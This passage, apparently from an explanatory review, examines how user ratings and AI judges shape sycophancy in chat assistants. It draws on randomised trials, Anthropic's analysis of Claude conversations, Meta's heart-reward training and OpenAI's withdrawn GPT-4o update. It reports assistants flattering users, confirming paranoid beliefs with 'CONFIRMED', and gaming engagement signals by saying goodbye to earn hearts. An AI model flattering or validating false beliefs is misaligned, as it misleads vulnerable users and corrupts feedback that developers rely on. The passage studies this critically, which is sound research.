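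Kirk and colleagues made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in the model's internal activations. The versions ranged from a cold, formal assistant to one that joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and tried to build a relationship. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version for a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single conversation and answered a final questionnaire a month later.

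After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grew to like the relationship-avoiding ones. Averaged over the month, the relationship-seeking versions also scored 5.4 points higher for likeability. Helpfulness ratings never differed detectably.

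Attachment, by contrast, grew. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warm ones, though people felt less understood over time. After a month, people who had used a warm version scored 5.8 points higher on wanting to seek AI companionship in future than those who had used a cold one. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. About 23% of participants came to want the assistant more while liking it less, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that the warm versions led to one extra such case for every 23 people. None of this made a discernible difference to participants' emotional or social health.

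Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences systematically overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. The shrinking lead supports this, but a developer who had waited four weeks to collect engagement ratings would still have found that people preferred the warm versions. Training can magnify even a small preference, as the earlier worked example showed. Participants also rated each day's new conversation and never re-rated an old one, so someone bored by the twentieth conversation might still have stood by their rating of the first.

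The appeal of agreement may last longer than that of relationship-seeking, which overlaps with flattery but isn't the same. In the main trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 Americans either used no assistant or discussed personal decisions with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one, in 12 sessions over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where easy validation might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People found the sycophantic assistant more helpful than the others throughout, and they felt increasingly understood by it, even though it had no memory of earlier sessions.

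They were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral assistant, but they spent no less time with others. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the assistant as to friends and family. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and three weeks is too short to tell whether the difference would grow or fade.

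*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a similar change in what people want. After 28 days of assigned conversations with an AI system, participants said whom they would prefer to talk to about personal matters. The odds of choosing AI were about three times as high for those who had discussed personal topics as for those whose conversations had been impersonal, and 2.25 times as high for those free to discuss anything as for that same impersonal group. Tripling the odds would raise a 10% share to 25%, for example.

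### Telling people, and asking them again

If people approve of flattery because they don't realise what it is, telling them should lower their approval. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with the sycophantic assistant from the *Science* study. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI. The third group's banner added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the fourth group's also said that this had harmed people's relationships and wellbeing.

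The plain AI label had no measurable effect. The two explicit warnings reduced trust in the assistant by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and made people slightly less likely to say they would use it again. People still felt just as understood and cared for. Their belief that they were in the right fell by 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, which could be chance, and their willingness to make amends barely changed.

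The title draws a sharper contrast between perception and influence than these numbers support. A drop of 0.09 is close to one of 0.11, even though only the second is statistically significant. The researchers had decided beforehand that an effect of 0.15 would be worth having, and for both explicit warnings the uncertainty range for feeling in the right extends past 0.15, so a small useful effect remains possible. Still, a warning displayed throughout the conversation left most of the approval intact.

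People can recognise flattery when asked about it in a questionnaire. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic as more sycophantic than others by 2.3 standard deviations, a very large difference. It may be easier to notice that a chatbot flatters in general than to suspect its praise of one's own conduct. Warning people about a particular answer they received, and showing them the argument it left out, would be a fairer test of whether they still approve of it once they know more.

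*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to asking people for a second judgment, though it is not about flattery. The study used a browser extension that asks people to rate a conversation with an assistant as soon as it ends, on qualities such as accuracy, relevance and trustworthiness. When the extension later detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a request for travel advice, it asks whether they would now rate the conversation differently. Eight people used it for two weeks, and 71 of their 182 recorded conversations led to a follow-up.

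Ratings of trust and relevance changed most, and most changes in trust were downward. Participants attributed these to what they had since checked or found out, rather than to the passage of time, as we would expect if they had lacked facts when they gave their first ratings. But the evidence is thin. The change in trust had a *p*-value of 0.045, and six qualities were tested. If the tests were independent, at least one result that strong would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Asking people whether they would change a rating may also prompt them to change it.

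A version of this study could answer the question about flattery directly if it included candid answers for comparison. Ratings that start high tend to fall whatever the answer was like, so the quantity of interest is

$$(\text{first rating} - \text{later rating})_{\text{flattering}} \;-\; (\text{first rating} - \text{later rating})_{\text{candid}}$$

If ratings of flattering answers fell from 6.0 to 5.2 and ratings of candid answers fell from 5.5 to 5.0, only 0.3 points of the 0.8-point drop for flattering answers would be specific to flattery. People would still prefer the flattering answers by 0.2 points.

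Researchers have occasionally asked about regret as well. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people had several sessions with a chatbot that either didn't adapt to them or adapted using a survey or its memory of earlier conversations. Neither kind of personalisation significantly changed how much people regretted their decisions or what they had shared. The trial varied personalisation rather than how much the chatbot agreed with them, so it provides little evidence about whether people regret having been flattered.

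### What people say at leisure

When people say what they want from AI in general, rather than judging a particular answer, they tend to ask for candour. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which truthfulness came up more often than any other value people wanted from AI. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 228 people rated the kinds of support they would want with a personal problem. They valued emotional support and validation much less from an AI system than from someone close to them, but valued practical advice about equally from both.

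People behaved differently when the team let 500 others try three unlabelled assistants and pick one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and they were no more likely than the rest to say it gave the most useful advice. Nearly half chose the neutral or the challenging assistant, which is easy to overlook when a preference model reduces everyone's choices to one score.

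Economists call what people say they want their stated preference and what they choose their revealed preference. Either can differ from what people would endorse after reflection. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that people ranked urgency as the main reason they wanted help with a piece of writing, but urgency had almost no relation to their choices. The effort the writing would take predicted those choices best. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), the feature most strongly associated with high ratings was an answer's length, which few people would defend as a value after thinking about it. The survey of people's priorities had not asked about length.

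Stated preferences seem to last. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people the instructions they had written for an ideal AI system about 22 months earlier, and 92% agreed that these still represented what they wanted. Some may have agreed partly out of loyalty to an answer labelled as their own, since participants in Wu's experiment defended answers they had never chosen. But the result doesn't support the idea that people's general wishes are as changeable as their clicks.

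Online complaints come closer to showing people's second thoughts about real use. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts from the second half of 2025, with about 140,000 comments, from Reddit's ChatGPT forum. Many users found the praise merely irritating. Others described harm, including a person with health anxiety who said that ChatGPT fed the anxiety by repeatedly supplying illness statistics without question. Some tested the assistant by proposing bad business ideas or presenting their own work as somebody else's. Users also tried to suppress the flattery by giving the assistant a stricter persona or rewording their requests.

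Noshin and colleagues also found people who sought out affirmation, often while dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation. Some of them may need disagreement more than most people do, but the researchers argue against eliminating sycophancy and favour designs that adapt to context.

The forum posts can't show how common either attitude is. Noshin and colleagues searched for 73 words related to sycophancy, which selected people who had something to say about it, and estimated the frequency of each theme by counting words. About 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concern. Users who are satisfied or never noticed the flattery have little reason to post. Experiments avoid this kind of selection by assigning people to an assistant, but some participants might have abandoned or reconfigured that assistant at home.

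### Which causes of the gap these designs can detect

The easiest cause to detect is enjoyment that people don't mistake for usefulness, because researchers can ask about enjoyment and usefulness separately. Kirk and colleagues' participants liked the warm assistants more but didn't find them more helpful. Separate questions don't always distinguish the two, since participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial also rated the sycophantic assistant higher on helpfulness. Researchers would also have to ask whether people wish they enjoyed an answer less, because enjoying it doesn't imply that wish.

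Trials lasting weeks can also detect changes in what people want. Kirk and colleagues assigned the assistants at random, so the stronger wish for AI companionship can't simply reflect lonelier people choosing warmer assistants. This doesn't show whether the change is bad. The researchers could have asked people at the start whether they would welcome it.

The main experiments didn't test whether learning missing facts would change people's ratings, though this would be simple to do. Cheng and colleagues could have told participants that the forum had blamed the person in the story and then asked them to rate the reply again. The warning labels gave participants a fact about the assistant but none about the quarrel.

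Misjudged consequences are the hardest to detect with these designs. Cheng and colleagues measured whether people intended to apologise, but not whether a friendship survived. Ibrahim and colleagues did find one possible consequence, the slightly lower satisfaction with other people. But participants could not have known whether the assistant had caused it, so they would have had no reason to think worse of its answers.

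## Deployed assistants: user ratings, a withdrawn update and later regret

People who act on an assistant's advice sometimes return to the same conversation and describe what happened. The companies that run assistants hold these conversations, along with users' ratings, so they can look for consequences that a questionnaire at the end of an experiment would miss. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have each published some findings.

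### How Claude's users rated conversations that could mislead them

*Who's in Charge?*, the 2026 study that also tested Anthropic's preference model, is mainly about real conversations. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million of them, which consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort one of three things:

- the user's beliefs, as when Claude confirms a self-diagnosis based on vague symptoms;
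- the user's value judgements, as when someone relies on Claude to tell them whether they are a good person;
- the user's actions, as when someone lets Claude script their messages to a partner.

They measured the potential for distortion because they could rarely tell from a transcript what a person valued or did next. One Claude model removed plainly technical conversations, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

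| Potential to distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe potential was much more common in personal conversations, appearing in about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software, which made up some 40% of all use. Where beliefs were at risk, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation. In some severe cases, Claude answered "CONFIRMED" to people who thought that relatives or intelligence agencies were watching them. Users usually asked for this kind of answer, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and seldom disputed it.

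To find out how users felt about such conversations, the team graded a second set of 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 in which the user had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion.

The data don't show that users prefer to be misled, because nobody in this dataset saw an alternative answer. Someone who gave a thumbs-up when Claude called their partner toxic might have liked a more careful reply just as much. The rating also applies to a whole conversation, so a user may have been thanking Claude for something else in it. People who discuss their troubles may rate more generously than people debugging code, although Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every topic, which makes this explanation less likely.

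Timing could also have produced some of the difference. The share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and conversations with potential for distortion became more common over the same period, so a disproportionate number of them come from months when ratings were higher in general. If they were twice as common from June 2025 onwards as before, their average would be almost a point above the overall 79.8%, even if users in any given month rated them the same as other conversations. Timing could not explain a difference of more than about four points, the gap between the overall average and the best month. The paper reports a check by topic but none by month.

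Users may also stand by their high ratings later. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their result could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and an exhausted person who asks an assistant to plan their evening may be glad of it the next day. The safest conclusion, which Sharma and colleagues also draw, is the weaker one that users don't find these conversations obviously unpleasant, since that should show in the ratings and doesn't.

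### Users who came back with regrets

The team also looked for signs that distortions had actually occurred. In the December sample, they found evidence of a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and of a distorted action in 0.018%. They found no distorted value judgements in that sample, but they found some in the rated conversations.

In the rated set, users gave well below-average ratings when they had acted on Claude's influence or adopted its value judgements, and above-average ratings when they had adopted false beliefs. One summary of about 50 cases describes people who used Claude's drafts or coaching to message family members, former partners and people they were attracted to. Many later wrote that they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

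The low ratings are partly due to how the study defined the groups. The grader could count an action as distorted only if the user acted because of Claude and also expressed regret, resentment or a recognition that the action didn't reflect their own judgement. The rule for value judgements was similar. Someone who sent Claude's message and was pleased with the result would not count.

Suppose 1,000 people send a message that Claude drafted. Of these, 900 are content, and 85% of them press thumbs-up. The other 100 say they regret sending it, and 40% of them press thumbs-up. The study's method would count only those 100 and give a rate of 40%, although the rate among everyone who sent a message is 80.5%. Anthropic therefore overstates the finding when it writes that users tend to rate these conversations poorly once they appear to have acted on them, because the finding covers only people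 who acted and then said they regretted it.

Users also didn't rate the same advice twice. The graded transcripts stop at the message the user rated, so users who expressed regret did so before rating, and some may have been rating Claude's apology. The study shows that a gap between first approval and later judgement occurs in real use, and that people sometimes describe it unprompted. It can't be used to estimate how common the gap is, because someone like the sister whose brother stopped answering her calls would appear in the data only if she had reopened the conversation and told Claude about it.

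### False beliefs and the limits of waiting

The grader used a different rule for beliefs. A user could qualify without expressing regret, either by acting on a false belief or by saying that the conversation had strengthened it. The instructions gave "thanks for opening my eyes" as an example of qualifying evidence. People who thank an assistant will tend to rate it well, so the definition also partly explains the high ratings in this group.

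Even so, this group matters most for the choice between immediate and later ratings. Hindsight feedback works when events expose the mistake, as they do when a customer unpacks a television and finds that it isn't 8K. Many of the beliefs in the Claude conversations would be hard for any event to disprove. For example, a man might become convinced, with an assistant's encouragement, that his colleagues are monitoring him. If he confronts them and they become guarded around him, he may take their caution as proof. If the developer asks him to rate the conversation again a month later, he may rate it higher than he did at first.

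The study's summary of such cases mentions lost money, damaged relationships and isolation, and notes that most of the users went on believing, so they didn't trace these harms back to the assistant. With more information, the man would presumably reject the answer that misled him, but he will never give a rating that records this. Training on ratings collected a month later would reward the assistant for encouraging him, and might penalise one whose doubts had left him annoyed.

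Only someone who doesn't share the belief can identify these cases, which brings back the weaknesses of third-party judgement. Claude Opus 4.5 judged from the transcript alone whether a belief was false or unfounded. This is reasonable when a user claims to be a divine messenger, but much harder when the claim is about what other people think or intend, which was the most common subject of potentially distorted beliefs. Some users who suspected a partner of lying will have been right, and they knew things about the partner that weren't in the transcript.

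### A rise without a known cause

Among the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025 but staying below 10% throughout. Signs of distorted beliefs also became more common, reaching about 1% of rated conversations by August before falling somewhat. Anthropic reports that sycophancy declined from one generation of its models to the next over roughly the same period.

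The increase began soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to those models, noting that the rates rose over several months, whereas a new model would be expected to cause a sudden jump. People were also discussing personal subjects more, but this can't fully explain the increase, because the rates also rose within the riskiest subjects. Signs that users were vulnerable increased markedly. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started giving ratings.

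Personal conversations may also have become a larger share of rated conversations because better models gave people fewer basic failures to complain about. In the monthly ratings, the thumbs-down share fell from 24.3% to 16.3%. If this happened only because thumbs-down ratings became rarer, the pool of rated conversations would have shrunk by about a tenth, and a type of conversation that had made up 5% of the pool would have risen to about 5.5%. Fewer complaints may have contributed, but they could account for a large rise only if people had also stopped giving thumbs-up for routine help.

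The study also found that in months when people talked more about mental health, a larger share of those conversations had potential for distortion, with a correlation of 0.92. For software the correlation was −0.92. The positive correlation does not establish that users prefer distortion, because two quantities that both rise over a year will correlate strongly whether or not one affects the other. The authors add that it could appear even if users disliked distortion in every subject, provided they disliked it less in some than in others.

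### Training on hearts at Meta

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the Meta AI chatbot partly on its users' reactions and tested the result on the public. Users can press and hold a message to attach a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction, and about one message in 1,000 gets one.

The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with users coming back. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. These correlations do not show that the quality of the answers brought people back, since someone who enjoys chatbots may both give hearts and return.

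Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a message would receive a heart, using a million examples, a tenth of which had one. The company then trained three versions of Llama-3-70B with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, varying only the weight given to predicted hearts. It assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
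|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that received a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gain of 28% amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Han and colleagues calculated their margins of error as though every message were independent, but they had assigned people rather than messages to groups, and one person can give many hearts. The true margins are probably wider. The smaller gain, with a *p*-value of 0.034, might not remain statistically significant if the calculation grouped messages by user, but the larger one very likely would.

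They describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the middle version and 16% for the last. These percentages mean little, because only the differences between such scores are meaningful. The Bradley–Terry formula converts those differences into predicted choices. A gap of 0.25 implies that annotators would choose the original model's answer over the most heart-driven one's about 56% of the time, and a gap of 0.07 implies about 52%. The loss is modest but not negligible. However, it is the helpfulness model's prediction, and Meta did not check it against people's choices in this experiment.

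The most visible change was in tone. The trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, although their answers were about as long as before. They also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions and tended to end the conversation. Users often give a heart to say goodbye, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, so the models learned to say goodbye. One replied to a user's greeting by saying it had been nice to chat. The version with the highest weight sometimes replied to gibberish with one farewell after another.

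Han and colleagues did not measure whether the models agreed more often with false claims, so the experiment isn't direct evidence of sycophancy. But the heart-based reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes marked down appropriate refusals, so any protection for accuracy had to come from the other two rewards. The loss of follow-up questions could matter as well, because an assistant could have learned that the sister's accusation was a guess only by asking her. The biggest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, and relationships were also where potential for distortion was most common among Claude's users.

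### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used a related signal in ChatGPT, and the consequences were much more public. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

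OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer post three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

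Changes that look harmless separately can have this effect because training reacts so strongly to small differences in reward. The following numbers are invented. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1 point higher. If the thumbs signal has weight *w* and the primary signal has the rest, flattery's overall advantage is

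$$w \times 1 - (1-w) \times 0.3$$

The next table assumes a model that flatters 30% of the time before training and a penalty weight β of 0.05, as in the earlier worked example.

| Weight on thumbs | Flattery's advantage | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.17 | 1% |
| 0.2 | −0.04 | 16% |
| 0.3 | +0.09 | 72% |

A developer who tested only the first two settings would see less flattery than before training and might conclude that the thumbs signal is safe. Training starts to increase flattery when the signal's weight passes about 0.23. Anything else that weakened the primary signal would lower this threshold.

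OpenAI's standard tests before release generally had good results, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They did not explicitly raise sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' response. It released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

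The A/B tests were a weak safeguard because they relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal OpenAI had just added to training. If a model learns to earn approval by flattery, a test that counts approval will record an improvement. Meta's results show how closely a training signal can match a live test. Across ten versions of its chatbot, the average score from the heart-predicting reward model had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. Han and colleagues treat this as a reason to trust the reward model as a forecast, which is justified for hearts, but they also warn against using it without separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety.

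OpenAI's accounts give only tentative support to the claim that thumbs ratings make assistants sycophantic, though the episode is often cited as proof. The company called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It changed several things at once, and it published neither results for a model trained without the thumbs reward nor measurements of how sycophantic the update was. User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI was monitoring over the weekend when it decided that something had gone wrong, but the company didn't say whether the public's ratings had turned negative or whether other complaints persuaded it.

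OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy in its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would change how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with answers people come to regret, but less with the man who still believes his colleagues are watching him, because he remains satisfied with what he was told.

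### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

The argument over GPT-4o's personality continued after OpenAI restored the earlier version. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, then brought it back for paying subscribers after strong protests. The reversal came within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February.

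Users protested again. In *Fortune*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributed the protests partly to the newer model's colder personality, and PiunikaWeb (2026) described plans for demonstrations at OpenAI's headquarters. TechRadar quotes OpenAI as explaining that people had complained earlier because they wanted more time to move work such as creative projects to another model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

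These users had known the model for months, and many had since tried its replacement, so their preference was more considered than a thumbs-up at the end of a chat. It is some evidence that people can endorse warmth after thinking about it. It is much weaker evidence that they endorse flattery, because the model they defended was not the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn after a few days. Some complaints also had little to do with warmth. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of breaking promises about how long the model would remain available and of giving too little notice.

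Long use could also have created the preference. Similarly, in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a warm assistant left people more inclined to seek AI companionship. The protests would look the same whether users were defending something good for them or had become attached in a way they would once have wished to avoid.

It is also unclear how many people felt this way. OpenAI reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in late 2025, and 0.1% of them would be about 800,000 people. The percentage probably understates the model's appeal, since OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers and most people use ChatGPT without paying. But some of these users may have wanted the model for a particular task, and the number who protested was surely far smaller.

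OpenAI says the complaints "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had changed personalities and new settings for warmth and enthusiasm. These settings let people choose warmth in advance, rather than while a particular answer is flattering them. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether a warmer setting also makes the model agree with users more, as happened when Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warm.

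## Feedback written by AI models: does it carry over the preference for pleasing answers?

OpenAI's thumbs ratings and Meta's heart reactions came from users. Developers now also get a lot of feedback from language models, which can grade far more answers than people have time to read. A developer can give the grading model written instructions on what to reward, so its feedback could reflect a more considered view than a quick thumbs-up. But it could also repeat human raters' preference for pleasing answers, because grading models have usually been trained on human ratings themselves.

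### How a language model grades answers

Patel (2025) explains in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* that picking the best of several answers is easier than writing a good one. Somebody still has to read all the answers, however. With AI-generated feedback, a language model makes some or all of the choices that a preference model learns from.

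Anthropic introduced the best-known version in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution. A model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against one of the principles and rewrote them. The researchers then trained the model on the rewrites. The retrained model wrote two answers to each request. A judge model read the request, both answers and a randomly chosen principle, and answered a multiple-choice question about which answer was better by that principle.

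The researchers recorded the probability that the judge gave to each choice, which contains more information than the choice alone. If the judge gives answer A a probability of *q*, a preference model that fits this label exactly will satisfy

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A judge that assigns 80% probability to its choice produces a reward gap of about 1.4. A judge that favours pleasing answers by only 52.5% to 47.5% produces a gap of 0.10, the same as in the earlier worked example.

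Anthropic used the AI judge only to compare responses for harmfulness. People still compared them for helpfulness, so any preference for agreement in their choices could reach the assistant as before.

A developer can also skip the preference model and use the judge's scores directly as rewards. In a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the assistant writes several answers to one request and the judge scores each of them. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its *advantage*, which, apart from a tiny constant, is

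$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where *r*ᵢ is the answer's reward, μ is the average for the group and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the assistant writes eight answers, and the judge gives the two most pleasing ones 5 out of 5 and the other six 4. The pleasing answers get an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. If the judge had given the other six only 1 out of 5, the advantages would have been exactly the same, because dividing by σ removes the size of the difference. When nothing else separates the answers, a judge that marks pleasing ones up by a single point has as much influence as one that marks them up by four.

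Several developers use AI models to judge answers for training. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that Claude uses the company's current constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI describe a judge model that is given the company's safety rules and scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its open model OLMo 3. GPT-4.1 produced about half of the preference pairs in that data by choosing between answers from 23 other models, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026).

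### Where a preference for pleasing answers can enter

The AI judge is usually a chat assistant trained on human ratings, so it may favor the same qualities those raters did. Its written criteria, or rubric, may also describe validation as good conduct. Or the developer may ask the judge to predict how satisfied the user would be, in which case its scores stand in for immediate approval. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, for example, simulated shoppers rated false claims about televisions highly until the simulation revealed what they had bought.

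The right fix depends on which of these is the cause. A better judge would not help if the rubric required it to avoid correcting people. If the judge didn't know whether the television has 8K, changing the rubric would not supply that information.

### Do AI judges like flattery?

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared AI judges with people. They generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to flatter the user more, then rewrote that version to remove the flattery. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any quirks of rewriting would affect both.

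Three people judged each pair, and the majority chose the flattering version about half the time. Three general-purpose models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75–85% of the time. With 100 pairs, chance could move the human figure by about ten points, too little to explain the difference.

The researchers also tested four open reward models that other developers had trained on a large collection of preference datasets. These chose flattery about as often as people did. This is the opposite of what we might expect if AI judges pick up a liking for flattery from human ratings, since the liking should then be clearest in models trained specifically to predict preferences. But the collection included at least one dataset built to make AI evaluators less biased, which may partly explain the result.

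Reward models can choose flattery as often as people do without choosing it in the same cases. Before any correction, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs. Random choices would disagree on 50%, so these models were not much better than chance at predicting which flattering answers people would like.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove this and other biases by giving the reward models extra training pairs, in which a good answer beat a worse one that GPT-4o had rewritten to show the bias. On sycophancy, the retrained models chose flattery less often, but their disagreement with people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The researchers call this overcorrection, because the models had already chosen flattery slightly less often than people did. That description is right if the aim is to predict people's immediate choices. If the aim is to predict what they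 would choose after thinking about it, the corrected models might be better, but we can't tell from this experiment.

The human raters were also judging flattery aimed at someone else, about an opinion they may not have shared. The person who asked might have enjoyed it more. So the AI judges favored flattery more than the human raters did, but not necessarily more than users do. Newer models have since replaced all three AI judges.

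An AI judge that favors compliments may still reject answers that endorse errors. Blank and colleagues had another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, check the preference data for OLMo 3. When only one of two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred in 10.6% of cases, compared with 87.3% when the premise was true. By contrast, when only one answer agreed inappropriately with the user, human voters in Chatbot Arena preferred it about 55% of the time.

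The two figures come from different questions and use different definitions, so the real difference may be smaller. GPT-4.1 also chose only about half of the OLMo 3 pairs. In most of the others, the preferred answer came from a much larger model than the rejected one, and larger models know more. Even so, this dataset strongly favoured correcting mistakes, so preference data made by AI systems doesn't have to favour agreeing with them.

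### Rubrics that reward agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta tested what happens when the written criteria favour validation. They started with 3,602 values that earlier researchers had identified in 308,210 real conversations between people and AI systems. Claude 4 Sonnet rated how likely each value was to make a model sycophantic if a judge gave it too much weight. For the 200 values it rated highest, it also read 20 scenarios, each with a sycophantic answer and a more appropriate one, and predicted which answer a judge would prefer if it strongly prioritised the value.

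The team kept the values most closely linked to sycophancy and dropped near-duplicates, leaving 20, including empathy, supportiveness, courtesy and mentorship. They chose values likely to favour agreement, so the experiment tests whether the problem can occur under conditions that encourage it. They didn't check Claude's ratings against those of people or another model.

Claude Opus then wrote a grading rubric for each value. Its instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but many of the rubrics come close to requiring it. Under the social harmony rubric, the best answers "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The supportiveness rubric penalises answers that challenge the user's position, and the user compliance rubric penalises any answer that questions the user's assumptions. Each value also had an opposite rubric, which for social harmony rewards factual corrections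 even when they cause friction.

The team trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, with GRPO. Llama wrote eight answers to each request, and another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each answer from 1 to 5 using one of the rubrics. The requests came from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but the human choices in those datasets were not used in training. After 1,000 steps, a separate grader measured how often each trained model failed to challenge claims that warranted a challenge.

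| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Stresses the value (average of 20 models) | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Stresses the opposite (average of 20 models) | 36.93% |

For all 20 values, the model trained to favour the value agreed inappropriately more often than the one trained to favour its opposite. If the rubrics made no difference, a result this consistent would occur about once in a million tries. The gap was widest for supportiveness, at 6.0 points, followed by narrative integrity (accepting the user's account of events) at 4.7 and social harmony at 4.0. Of the 20 models trained to favour a value, all but the one trained on mentorship exceeded the neutral rate.

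An increase is unsurprising given the rubrics, but its small size is more surprising. A judge instructed to reward agreement raised the rate by only about 2 points over a neutral judge. One reason may be that the training was short. Each model was trained on about 16,000 requests, 16 per step, which was roughly half of those available. The average gap between the paired models was still growing, from 1.1 points at step 250 to 1.7 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000, so longer training might well have widened it further.

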